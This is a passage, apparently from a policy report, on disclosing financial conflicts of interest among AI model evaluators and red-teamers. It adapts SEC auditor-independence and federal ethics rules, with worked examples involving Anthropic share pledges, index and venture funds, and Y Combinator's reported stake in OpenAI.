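The audit rules support his point about the marriage. An auditor whose spouse was president of the client could not take part in the audit, whatever shares the couple owned. This is a reason to stay out of some decisions, but it does not justify withholding the amount. The critic had to guess how much Karnofsky stood to lose because there was no figure to consult.

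Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Daniela Amodei held about 241.4 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some options and stock units. At Anthropic's November offering price of $83, they would be worth about $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options. If she gave away 80% of that, she would still have about $4 billion.

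All seven Anthropic co-founders have made the 80% pledge. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The co-founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. A disclosure form should therefore count pledged shares at full value until the owner has transferred them, and list the pledge on a separate line.

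Karnofsky's position has also changed. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy, which the company had not announced. He now works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the kind of voluntary commitment he had studied at Carnegie. Amodei's reported total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky. Readers can expect an Anthropic employee to have a stake in the company, but they had less reason to expect it of a think-tank scholar, and a form that asked only about the scholar's own investments could have missed it.

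The case also exposes two gaps in the SEC's rules on family members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, and the definition of close family excludes in-laws. The 5% threshold is also far too high for the largest AI developers. Lichtenberg estimates that each co-founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, so none of their personal holdings would reach it.

An AI rule could require covered people to disclose all the interests of their spouses, partners and dependents. For parents, adult children, siblings and in-laws, it could require them to disclose only the senior jobs at a developer and the holdings above a fixed sum, such as $1 million, that they already know about. The sum is a matter of judgement, but a fixed amount would work better than a percentage, because even a small percentage of a trillion-dollar company is a very large holding.

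### Donors whose wealth is in a developer's shares

METR was once open to donations from individual employees of frontier developers. In a fundraising appeal, it said that it excluded senior decision-makers and would keep such gifts below half of its funding. It said it needed donations because it competed with developers for researchers and a lack of funds limited its hiring. METR now says on its *Why donate?* page that it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of" frontier-company employees. The page gives no date or reason for the change, but METR was refusing these gifts by December 2026.

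METR's old cap was generous. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, which would have been within the cap if none of the donors were senior decision-makers. Few nonprofits could lose that much income without cutting staff. A cap on the total also does not account for connections between donors. For example, twenty employees of one developer may all have less to give if its share price falls.

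The new wording rules out more than direct donations from employees. An employee can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity makes the grant, but at the employee's direction, so METR would have to refuse it.

However, METR screens donors by where they work, not by what they own. A former employee, early investor or foundation with a large stake in an AI developer could still donate. METR publishes the names of many of its funders, including foundations, pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but readers cannot tell from the names alone which funders own shares in a developer. The ICML funding map also identifies funders but not their shareholdings.

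When a donor owns shares in an AI developer and funds an evaluator, the evaluator benefits from a rise in the share price only if the donor then gives it more money. The evaluator's exposure therefore depends on how much of its budget comes from the donor and how much of the donor's wealth is in the developer.

Suppose a donor provides 25% of an evaluator's budget, holds 80% of their wealth in one developer's shares, and gives away a fixed fraction of their total wealth each year. If the shares lose half their value, the donor's wealth falls by 40%, so the evaluator loses 10% of its budget. If the donor held only 5% of their wealth in the shares, the evaluator would lose about 0.6%.

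This calculation assumes that the donor cuts every grant equally. A billionaire could easily keep paying a $1 million grant after a crash, or stop paying it because of a critical report while the shares were still rising. Money already handed over without conditions gives the donor much less power than a grant that comes up for renewal each year. A disclosure should therefore include when the funding ends and who decides whether to renew it.

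Anthropic's listing has created many potential donors to whom this applies. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation programme and that employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Evaluators therefore have a few months to decide what they will accept and disclose before most of this stock can be donated.

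Some of the money that Anthropic employees give to charity will come from Anthropic itself. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. At the higher rate, Anthropic supplies $750,000 of every $1 million in stock that goes to charity. An evaluator that refuses money from developers but accepts gifts from their staff would need to ask whether a gift includes matched shares.

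Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so an evaluator should report any grant from it as money from the developer.

The donors say they want to do good. Pollard quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan recalling a conversation with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, about which charitable causes could do the most good. The co-founders have not decided who will receive their pledged shares, and Anthropic says it will publish more about how it will govern the fund. Nothing in these accounts suggests a plan to influence evaluators, but an evaluator's exposure to the share price does not depend on the donor's intent.

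A donor can remain connected to shares after giving them to a charity. Dario Amodei has moved 4.6 million Anthropic shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into donor-advised funds. He no longer owns them but still votes them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two irrevocable proxies give him the votes of charitable shareholders. Until a charity sells such shares, the money it has for grants also depends on Anthropic's share price. Evaluators should therefore ask who gave the shares and whether the charity has sold them.

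A foundation can also have a conflict through a grant-maker whose spouse owns billions of dollars' worth of AI shares, even if its endowment holds none. When Karnofsky stepped away from Open Philanthropy, he said it would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. Grantees should disclose a spouse's stake if they know of it and the grant-maker can decide on their funding.

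A workable rule could cover any donor who provides at least 10% of an evaluator's yearly revenue. The evaluator would ask whether the donor, or the person who controls the grant, has more than a quarter of their wealth in a developer the evaluator tests. Both thresholds are judgement calls. Donors may resent the question, so a yes-or-no answer should be enough. If a donor refused to answer, the evaluator could still take the money but would have to report the refusal.

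### A test for short-term red-teamers

An evaluator may hire a red-teamer for a few days because they speak a rare language or know a particular laboratory technique. The SEC decided that leased staff count as covered persons if they do a covered person's work, and its definition of the engagement team sets no minimum number of hours. If an AI rule copied this literally, someone who worked for one afternoon would have to complete the same form as the lead evaluator. Some specialists would reasonably decline the work because the fee was not worth the intrusion, and the evaluator would lose knowledge it could not easily replace.

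The simplest way to exempt people with minor roles is to set a minimum number of hours. The SEC restricts audit team members from moving to senior finance jobs at the client, but exempts those who spent ten hours or fewer on the audit, unless they led it or reviewed its quality. Hours are a poor guide to influence in red-teaming, however, because a tester can find a dangerous flaw in an afternoon and could choose not to report it.

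It would be better to ask whether anyone would notice if the red-teamer kept quiet about a serious flaw. If a second person tests the same risk, or staff review complete logs of the work, somebody probably would, and a short declaration is enough. If nobody else covers that risk, the published finding depends on the red-teamer's word alone, so the red-teamer should complete the lead evaluator's form.

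The short declaration should take no more than ten minutes. The red-teamer would state whether they or their immediate family own securities in the developer or a named competitor, and whether any of them work for one of these companies or are negotiating for a job there. The red-teamer would also name any private funds in which they or their immediate family have invested. The tester with 1% of a venture fund could easily name the fund, and the evaluator would then trace its holdings.

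Red-teamers would not have to value their holdings, list diversified funds or question their relatives. The evaluator would keep the answers confidential and publish only how many red-teamers reported an interest and what it did in response. An honest mistake would lead to a correction, as it can under the audit rule. A red-teamer who reported an interest could usually keep the contract and work on a risk that someone else was also testing.

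## Tracing stakes held through investment funds

When a red-teamer names a private fund on the short declaration, or a lead evaluator names one on the longer form, the evaluating organization still has to find out what the fund owns. An index fund's holdings are easy to find because it buys the shares on a published list and publishes what it owns, but a venture fund may own a dozen private companies and describe them only in confidential letters to its investors.

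Consider an invented evaluation firm whose lead evaluator is about to test a developer's new model. This person owns no shares in the developer but has $200,000 in an index fund and $100,000 in a venture fund. The index fund keeps 6% of its money in a large listed company, and a stake in the developer accounts for 7% of that company's value. The venture fund has 25% of its value in the developer. The look-through method multiplies the percentages along each chain:

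- index fund: $200,000 × 6% × 7% = $840
- venture fund: $100,000 × 25% = $25,000

The venture investment is half the size of the index investment but carries about thirty times the exposure. If the developer's value rose by 10%, the lead evaluator would gain $84 through the index fund and up to $2,500 through the venture fund, depending on how much of the profit the fund's manager takes.

The lead evaluator should be able to find the 6% on the index fund's website. To find the 7%, they would divide the value of the developer stake, as given in the listed company's accounts, by the company's market value. The 25% has to come from the venture fund's manager, whose last valuation may be months old and whose contract may forbid investors to share it. The lead evaluator can ask the manager for permission to disclose the percentage. If the manager refuses, the evaluator should record the refusal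 on the form and count the whole $100,000 as exposure to the developer. This overstates the stake, but it gives both the investor and the manager a reason to supply a more accurate figure.

### When the SEC treats a fund holding as direct

The SEC's ban on direct investments in an audit client also covers some investments made through a fund or other intermediary. The SEC uses two tests to identify them, neither of which appears in New York City's rules for auditors of hiring software.

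A holding counts as direct if the auditor controls the intermediary or takes part in its investment decisions, alone or with others. This test has no minimum percentage. Some people in the AI industry invest through small syndicates whose members vote on which start-ups to back. An auditor who voted in such a syndicate would have a direct investment in every company it owned, even one that made up 1% of the pool.

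A holding also counts as direct if the client makes up 20% or more of the intermediary's total investments, unless the intermediary is a "diversified management investment company". That term comes from the Investment Company Act of 1940 and covers many mutual funds. To be diversified, a fund must keep at least 75% of its assets in cash, government securities, other investment companies, or holdings in companies that each make up no more than 5% of the fund's assets and no more than 10% of that company's voting shares. The law does not restrict the other 25%, so a fund could put nearly a quarter of its money into one developer and still count as diversified.

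The lead evaluator's venture fund is not a diversified fund of this kind, and it has 25% of its value in the developer. The $25,000 would therefore count as a direct investment, which an auditor could not keep during the audit.

If the fund had only 19% of its assets in the developer, the lead evaluator's exposure would fall to $19,000 and the investment would become indirect. An auditor could then keep it unless it was material. If the lead evaluator had no savings outside the two funds, $19,000 would be about 6% of the total, and a cautious firm might call that material.

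The 20% line can forbid a small stake while allowing a much larger one. A person with $1,000 in a fund that has 25% of its value in the developer has a forbidden direct stake of $250. A person with $1 million in a fund that has 19% of its value in the developer has an exposure of $190,000, and might be allowed to keep it if they were wealthy enough. The line is better suited to identifying funds that are mainly a bet on one company than to measuring how much an investor stands to gain.

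A fund can also pass the 20% threshold without buying anything. If the developer makes up 19% of a fund and the other holdings keep their value, a rise of about 7% in the developer's value would take its share to 20%. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported that Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, about 34% above the offering price of $83. A fund with 16% of its value in Anthropic at the offering price would have passed 20% as soon as trading opened. The SEC's ban applies at any point during the audit, so an evaluator that adopted the 20% test would need to repeat the calculation whenever the developer raised money or listed its shares.

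The SEC does not treat a holding in a diversified fund that invests in the client as a material indirect investment if covered persons and their immediate families own no more than 5% of the fund's outstanding shares. In a $10 billion fund, 5% is $500 million, so almost nobody with money in a large diversified fund needs to calculate their share. The lead evaluator's $840 would qualify for this exception. It is also more remote than the exception requires, because the index fund owns shares in a company that owns part of the developer.

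The carve-out applies to covered persons and their families but not to the accounting firm itself. If it followed the SEC's wording, an evaluation organisation that invests its reserves in a diversified fund, as Epoch AI may do with part of its portfolio, could not simply rely on the 5% figure. It would have to consider whether the exposure was material to its finances. A drafter who wants to exempt an organisation's diversified reserves should therefore exempt them explicitly.

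The result can change if the lead evaluator buys the listed company's shares instead of the index fund. A $12,000 purchase would create the same $840 exposure, but the SEC bars a direct investment in a company if the company's stake in the client is material to the company and the company can exercise significant influence over the client. A 7% stake might well be material, and a large investor can often influence a developer through board seats or contracts. If both conditions were met, the evaluator could not hold even one share. This part of the SEC's rule addresses influence over the client, which the look-through calculation does not measure.

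### What federal officials may hold

US federal ethics law starts with a broader look-through rule. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interests Considerations* (2024), a guide from the agency that oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, treats an official who invests in a private fund as having a financial interest in everything the fund owns. The official must therefore stay out of matters affecting any of those holdings, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. The rule applies only if the official knows of the interest, but it has no equivalent of the 20% line.

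Most of the exemptions depend on the kind of fund and whether the shares are publicly traded. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* sets the limits below, which apply to the combined holdings of the official, a spouse and minor children.

| What the official holds | When the official may still take part |
|---|---|
| Diversified mutual fund | At any value |
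| Sector fund, if the affected company is outside the fund's sector | At any value |
| Sector fund, if the affected company is in the fund's sector | Up to $50,000 in all such funds for that sector |
| Publicly traded shares, if a company is a party to the matter, such as a bidder for a contract | Up to $15,000 in all affected parties |
| Publicly traded shares, if a company is affected but is not a party | Up to $25,000 in all affected companies |
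| Publicly traded shares, if the matter is general, such as a new regulation | Up to $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
| Shares in a private company | No exemption based on a small value |

The ethics rules, unlike the Investment Company Act, define a fund as "diversified" if it has no stated policy of concentrating on an industry, a business, a single foreign country or the bonds of one US state. In one of the regulation's examples, an official owns $100,000 of mutual funds that hold stock in a small computer company. None of the funds has such a policy, so the official may work on matters affecting that company. A fund that tracks large American companies could meet this test even if AI companies dominated its index.

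A fund that advertises itself as an AI fund would be a sector fund. The $50,000 limit applies to the official's whole investment in such funds, not just the part invested in the developer. An official with $60,000 in an AI fund that had 2% of its assets in a developer would be over the limit with an exposure of $1,200, while one with $45,000 in a fund that had 20% in the same developer would be under it with an exposure of $9,000. Officials don't have to do the look-through calculation, because they need to know only the fund's sector and the value of their own units.

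Some health-research policies set their threshold for sector funds at $5,000. An evaluator could use this lower figure for disclosure, since reporting a fund is much less of a burden than leaving a project. But a person with $6,000 in an AI fund that held 5% of its assets in a developer would then have to report an interest worth $300.

The federal dollar limits are old. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) created the sector-fund exemption and raised the smallest limit for shares from $5,000 to $15,000. The agency's *Public Participation Opportunities* lists its current rulemakings, none of which would change these exemptions.

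Now suppose the lead evaluator becomes a federal official and has to review a contract with the developer. The index fund is not a problem if it has no policy of concentrating its investments. The venture fund is, because the mutual-fund exemptions don't cover private funds and no small-value exemption covers shares in a private developer. The official would have a disqualifying interest whether it was worth $25,000, $19,000 or only $500.

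If the developer listed its shares on a stock market, the $25,000 stake would still exceed the $15,000 limit for work on the contract, but it would be just within the limit for helping to draft a general regulation. Even then, the official could still have a conflict if the fund is a partnership, because the law attributes the interests of the general partner, usually the manager, to the official. The Office of Government Ethics warns that the small-value exemptions may not resolve the conflict unless the general partner's interests are exempt too. There is an exemption for limited partners in partnerships with at least 100 limited partners, but the office has found that exemption's criteria difficult to meet.

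A fund that is still buying companies can create new conflicts after an official has checked its holdings. The office says monitoring each purchase is extremely difficult, and it encourages officials who know some or all of such a fund's holdings to sell their stakes. One sign that a fund is still buying is that its investors have promised to supply more money when the manager asks for it. An AI evaluator could ask about such promises on its disclosure form and require an update each time the fund reports to its investors.

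### When a form can leave out a fund's holdings

Federal officials who file financial reports do not have to list the holdings of an "excepted investment fund". They may name only the fund, although public filers must also give the range of its value and their income from it. The Office of Government Ethics' *Public Financial Disclosure* (2004) explains which funds qualify. The fund must be widely held, which the office generally takes to mean more than 100 participants, and the filer must neither control its investments nor be able to. It must also be either publicly available or widely diversified. A widely diversified fund has no more than 5% of its portfolio in any one issuer other than the US government, and no more than 20% in any one economic or geographic sector.

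The lead evaluator's index fund has 6% in one company, so it is not widely diversified in this sense. It still qualifies as an excepted fund because anyone can buy it. The venture fund is harder to classify. It has 25% in the developer, so it is not widely diversified either, but the office can consider a fund publicly available even if investors must meet a minimum income or net worth. A venture fund with several hundred investors that accepted anyone wealthy enough could therefore be an excepted fund, and a filer could name it without mentioning the developer.

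The filer would still have the conflict. The office's 2024 guide cautions that the excepted status limits what a person must report, not the law on conflicts of interest. An official could file a complete and accurate report that omits the developer, and still commit an offence by working on the developer's contract while knowing that the fund held shares in the developer.

This split works for the government because ethics officials can question the filer and examine the fund in private. Readers of an AI evaluation usually have no such official. If an evaluator copied only the reporting test, a stake held through a large venture fund could stay hidden, even though the form was meant to reveal it. A drafter should limit any exception to funds that publish their holdings, so that readers can look them up. Citations of the federal test should use its current section number, 2634.312, which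 the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 CFR Part 2634* lists under trusts, estates and investment funds, rather than the older number in the 2004 guide.

### A fund manager's share of the profits

People who run venture funds usually receive part of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. They may have put little of their own money into the fund, so a disclosure form that covers only the money they invested could miss most of their stake.

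Suppose a venture fund raised $100 million and is still worth that much, with $25 million of it invested in a developer. The managers are entitled to 20% of any profit, and one partner gets a tenth of their share. Since the fund has made no profit, the partner's entitlement would be worth nothing if the fund sold everything today. If the developer's value doubled and the other holdings stayed level, the fund would make $25 million, the managers would receive $5 million, and the partner would receive $500,000. If the developer's value halved, the partner's entitlement would still be worth nothing. A partner who evaluated the developer would therefore gain from good news and lose very little from bad news, while reporting a current value of zero.

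The Office of Government Ethics treats carried interest like an investment when it checks for conflicts of interest, but it does not let officials use the exemptions for small or diversified holdings, because carried interest is not an ownership interest. The law also attributes a fund's interests to any official who is its director, manager or employee, even if they own no part of it. For one year after such a person leaves the fund, the office's impartiality rule covers matters in which the fund is a party.

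The SEC's control test would cover a current manager, since managers take part in investment decisions. It may not cover a former partner, who no longer makes decisions but may be entitled to profits from old investments for years. An AI disclosure form should therefore ask about carried interest separately, including the person's percentage of the profits, the developer's share of the fund, and what the person would receive if the developer's value doubled. The last figure is hypothetical, but it is more informative than a current value of zero.

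### How a 10% ownership test went wrong

The SEC has already had to correct one ownership test that relied on a set percentage. Its auditor rules restrict loans as well as investments, because an auditor who owes money to a client may be reluctant to displease it. In 2000 the SEC extended the restriction to loans from a client's large shareholders. It wanted to cover lenders with a "special and influential role" at the client, and it used ownership of more than 10% of the client's shares as a proxy for that role, after first proposing 5%.

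The SEC's *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships* (2019) describes how the 10% test affected accounting firms. These firms borrow from many banks to pay their staff before clients pay them, and several banks may share one loan. Banks and brokers also hold mutual fund shares on behalf of their customers. The customers are the "beneficial owners", who own the shares in the economic sense, but the register may show only the bank, the "record owner". The 10% test counted both kinds of owner. An accounting firm could therefore lose its independence because one of its lenders held fund shares for customers, even if the lender had no say in how the fund was run.

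A lender could also cross the 10% line because of other investors' decisions. If a broker held $9 million of a $100 million fund for its customers, its share was 9%. If other investors then withdrew $11 million, that share rose to just over 10%, although the broker's customers had bought nothing. The broker, the fund and the auditor might find out only afterwards.

The SEC treated all the funds in an investment company complex, roughly a family of funds under linked management, as affiliates of the audited fund. An auditor could therefore breach the test by borrowing from a bank that held more than 10% of another fund in the family, even if the auditor did no work for that fund. A breach could stop a fund from selling shares or force it to pay for a second audit. The SEC also worried that frequent, harmless breaches would make audit committees and investors less attentive to serious ones.

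In June 2016 the SEC's staff told Fidelity, a large fund manager, that for 18 months they would not recommend enforcement in three situations where a lender held more than 10% of a Fidelity fund or other Fidelity entity. The lender could be holding the shares in its own name for customers, as an insurer for people with insurance contracts, or as a dealer that helped to create or trade shares in an exchange-traded fund. The auditor still had to conclude that it was objective and impartial. In 2017 the staff extended the relief until the SEC could amend the rule.

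The amended rule, which took effect in October 2019, excludes record owners and covers beneficial owners only if they have significant influence over the client. The auditor has to consider the owners it can identify "through reasonable inquiry" and, when examining its own loans, no longer has to treat the other funds in a family as part of the client. The SEC noted that the old test had also missed some powerful lenders, such as an investor that holds less than 10% of a fund but has a contractual right to replace the fund's investment adviser.

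An AI look-through rule should treat shares as belonging to whoever receives the gain, even if the share register lists another name. Otherwise, an evaluator that kept its money at a large bank might have to report shares that the bank held for customers. The rule should also specify how far people must search. It would be reasonable to require them to read a fund's latest report and send its manager one written question, but not to trace every investor in every company the fund owned.

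Replacing the percentage with a significant influence test is less suitable for an evaluator's own investments. The loan rule addressed what a lender might do to an auditor through its power over the client. An evaluator with $1 million at stake has an incentive to favour the developer even without any influence over it, and the size of the stake is the best simple measure of that incentive. Deciding whether influence is "significant" also requires judgement, and the person with the conflict would often be the first to make that decision. A drafter could use a dollar amount for the evaluator's own gain and keep the influence test for other parties, such as a company that owns part of the developer and also lends to the evaluator.

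The SEC may adjust its approach again. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that the agency's staff are reviewing its independence requirements and updating its published FAQs. Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl cited private equity firms' investments in accounting firms as one reason, and denied in June 2026 that the agency was trying to weaken the rules. In December 2025, he had said the agency had no immediate plans for new rules. Some companies complain that independence restrictions leave them few auditors to choose from. Anyone who copies the SEC's tests should give the date of the version used, since the rules could change.

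### AI developers in ordinary index funds

Until recently, ordinary savers could own part of a leading AI start-up mainly by holding shares in a larger company that had invested in it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, or between 3% and 4% of Microsoft's value. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Anthropic. These proportions change with each sale of shares, so tracing a real holding requires the figures in the companies' latest accounts. Alphabet and Meta also develop frontier models themselves, and index funds have held their shares for years.

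Two more developers listed their shares in 2026. SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had not listed by early December, but Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects it to be next.

Index funds will buy these companies sooner than they once would have. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21, 2026. Nasdaq's new rules allow some companies to enter after as few as 15 trading days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Gets Fast-Tracked Into The Nasdaq-100 Just Weeks After Its IPO* (2026). SpaceX entered under the same rules. An evaluator who already holds a Nasdaq-100 fund will therefore acquire a small stake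 in Anthropic without doing anything.

More than $800 billion follows the Nasdaq-100, and market estimates put the funds' purchases of Anthropic shares at about $6 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion. If those purchases are spread evenly, Anthropic will make up between 0.75% and 1.5% of each fund. A person with $200,000 in such a fund would have $1,500 to $3,000 in Anthropic, on top of any exposure through Alphabet and Amazon.

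There are good reasons to keep an exemption for index funds. Few people would expect a $3,000 stake to influence a safety evaluation, and excluding everyone with a retirement account would leave hardly anyone to do the work. An index investor also owns shares in the developer's competitors, so if a bad report on Anthropic sent its customers to Google, the fund might recover part of its loss.

Federal ethics law sets no ceiling on the exemption, however, and the SEC's 5% carve-out is too high to act as one. An evaluator with $3 million in a Nasdaq-100 fund would have between $22,500 and $45,000 in Anthropic, which is about as much as or more than the hypothetical lead evaluator has in a developer through the venture fund. Owning shares in competitors also doesn't offset the conflict of interest when a report affects the whole industry. An adviser who recommended strict limits on all frontier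 developers could lose money on most of the AI companies in the fund.

A disclosure rule could exempt diversified funds that publish their holdings unless the person's exposure to any one developer exceeds a fixed amount, such as $10,000, though the exact figure is a matter of judgement. At the Nasdaq-100 percentages above, a person would need between $670,000 and $1.3 million in the fund to reach $10,000, so most savers could skip the calculation. Government advisers whose work affects the whole industry could add up their exposure to all developers and compare the total with a separate limit.

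Private funds need stricter treatment because outsiders cannot look up what these funds own. A covered person should name every private fund they hold to the evaluation organisation, and the organisation should publish the developer's name and the amount when the exposure exceeds the same $10,000 threshold. The lead evaluator would disclose the venture holding at either 25% or 19%, but not the $840 in the index fund.

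A listing can also turn an indirect stake into a direct one, because venture funds often give their investors listed shares instead of selling them and distributing the cash. If the lead evaluator's fund did this during an evaluation, the lead evaluator could come to own $25,000 of the developer's shares directly. The SEC gives auditors up to 30 days to dispose of a forbidden investment they receive as an unsolicited gift or inheritance. An evaluator could allow the same time to sell shares received from a fund, but the lead evaluator should report receiving them immediately, since the test results may be due before the 30 days end.

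## Tracing stakes held through incubators and shared investors

The lead evaluator in the invented example has money in two funds, and the evaluation firm has its own investors. Start-ups that test AI models often raise money from incubators and venture capital firms, some of which own part of the developers being tested. Everyone at such a start-up could truthfully report having no stake in a developer even if one of the start-up's owners had billions of dollars invested in that developer.

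### How an incubator's money becomes shares

An incubator funds very young companies in groups, advises them for a few months and takes a small share of each. The best known is Y Combinator, in California. Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal* that it invests $500,000 in every company it accepts. Of this, $125,000 buys a fixed 7% of the company. The other $375,000 buys a further share, whose size depends on the terms the company later gives other investors.

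Y Combinator makes both investments through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a contract it created in 2013. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes it as a way to fund a start-up now in exchange for a right to shares later. The SAFE turns into shares automatically when the company holds a priced round, in which new investors buy shares at an agreed price. After all the SAFEs convert, the company sets aside shares for future staff and the new investors put in their money, which both reduce the percentage that each SAFE holder owns.

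Suppose the invented evaluation firm joined an incubator on these terms. It then raised money from other investors through SAFEs with a valuation cap of $15 million, the figure used to calculate how much of the company each investment buys. On the same terms, the incubator's $375,000 buys 2.5%, bringing its total to 9.5%. In the firm's first priced round, new investors pay $4 million for 20% of the company and the staff pool takes another 5%. This leaves the earlier holders with 75%, so the incubator's stake falls to 9.5% × 75%, or about 7%. The round values the firm at $20 million, so that stake is worth about $1.4 million.

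Until the priced round, the incubator owns no shares, so a form that asked the firm to list its shareholders would omit it. This could go on for years, because a SAFE has no expiry date. The incubator would still have a valuable interest. According to Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*, if someone buys the company, a SAFE holder receives the greater of its money back or what its shares would have been worth. If a buyer paid $100 million for the evaluation firm before any priced round, the $125,000 SAFE alone would bring the incubator about $7 million.

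The incubator's percentage can also rise, since Y Combinator has a right to invest in later rounds. In *A New Standard Deal*, Ralston (2020) announced a cut in that right to 4% of each round and noted that the incubator had originally paid about $20,000 for 6% of a company. An evaluator should therefore take the figure from its own records, not the incubator's current standard terms.

It can be harder to find out who owns the incubator's share. Y Combinator's older post *The New Deal* says that the incubator had no outside investors but got part of its money from a fund that did. Two stakes under Y Combinator's name could therefore benefit different people.

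### Three relations to ask about separately

An evaluator can be connected to a developer through an incubator or investor in three ways:

- An investor owns part of both companies. The evaluator gains nothing when the developer's value rises, so the investor's interest matters only if the investor can influence the evaluator.
- The developer owns part of the evaluator. This may give the developer votes, access to information or a say in whether the evaluator can raise more money.
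- A founder or employee of the evaluator owns part of the incubator's fund, and the fund owns part of the developer. This person gains when the developer's value rises, even if nobody puts any pressure on them.

Joining an incubator does not normally give a start-up's founders a share in the incubator's other companies, so a disclosure form should not assume that they have one. But a founder who used to work for the incubator or has invested in its fund may well have such a share, and the start-up's own ownership records would not show it. The form therefore needs separate questions about whether a founder has joined an incubator, worked for one or invested in its fund.

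### Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI, and Sam Altman's

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was running Y Combinator when he co-founded OpenAI, and a Y Combinator offshoot called YC Research provided early funding. In May 2026 the technology writer John Gruber reported that Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of OpenAI. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $5.1 billion.

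The valuation is well established, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives the same figure. The 0.6% is much less certain. Gruber got it from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, and he called the size of the stake "devilishly difficult information to obtain". Willison (2026) repeated the figure on May 5 but was quoting Gruber, so he is not a second source. Even if the true share were 0.3%, the stake would be worth more than $2.5 billion.

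Gruber raised the matter because reporters had quoted Paul Graham, a Y Combinator founder, on whether Altman could be trusted, and he argued that they should have told readers about Y Combinator's stake alongside the quotes. He also wrote that Graham personally had billions of dollars at stake, which is harder to support. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, are two of the four founding partners, but they would need about 40% of Y Combinator's stake to have $2 billion between them, and Gruber gives no figure for their share.

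In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. That December the AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Gruber quotes, called this "only half the truth". Marcus had found that Altman owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI, and guessed that this indirect stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

Altman confirmed the indirect interest in court on May 12, 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about omitting it from his Senate testimony. On August 3, a headline listed on Fortune's *Y Combinator* page still referred to his $3.3 billion fortune "without OpenAI equity".

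Altman's statement was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name. He could also argue that the interest was small compared with his other wealth and that he no longer ran the incubator. But the senators could not judge either point because they did not know the interest existed. If Gruber's figure is right, every 1% of Y Combinator's stake is now worth about $51 million. Altman's percentage is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what his interest is worth.

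Altman runs a developer, but an evaluator could give the same answer. A founder entitled to 0.01% of a $5.1 billion stake would have about $510,000 in the developer, roughly twenty times what the hypothetical lead evaluator holds through the venture fund. A disclosure form should therefore ask whether the founder would receive money, directly or through any company, fund or partnership, if the developer's value rose.

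OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may not reveal much more. The company has filed confidentially, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects closer scrutiny of Altman's personal investments. But the ownership table in a US listing document names outside shareholders only if they have more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Y Combinator's reported 0.6% stake, though worth billions, is far below that threshold.

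### Evaluation firms that Y Combinator has backed

At least two companies that test AI models have gone through Y Combinator. Andon Labs, from its winter 2024 group, created Vending-Bench, which measures how well a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs on a real shop in Anthropic's office, and xAI and Google have cited Vending-Bench results when launching models. Design Arena, from the summer 2025 group, asks people to choose between designs by different models and ranks the models by the votes.

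Both companies compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, so Y Combinator has had a financial interest in OpenAI as well as in the two companies that publish the rankings. On its standard terms, Y Combinator would have started with at least 7% of each of the two, though later funding rounds may have changed its share.

This overlap is not evidence that either firm has favoured OpenAI. Vending-Bench produces a score from a fixed simulation, which leaves less room for judgement than a written safety assessment, and Design Arena relies on users' votes. But each firm still decides which models to include, which settings to use and when to change the test. When a developer's launch announcement cites one of these rankings, a line naming the incubator and its holding in OpenAI would be useful to readers.

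### OpenAI's offer of tokens for equity

In May 2026 Altman offered every start-up in the current Y Combinator group $2 million worth of OpenAI tokens in exchange for a future stake in the start-up. The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups*, citing TechCrunch, The Verge and The Information, reports that the group has about 169 start-ups. If all of them accepted, OpenAI would supply about $338 million in tokens.

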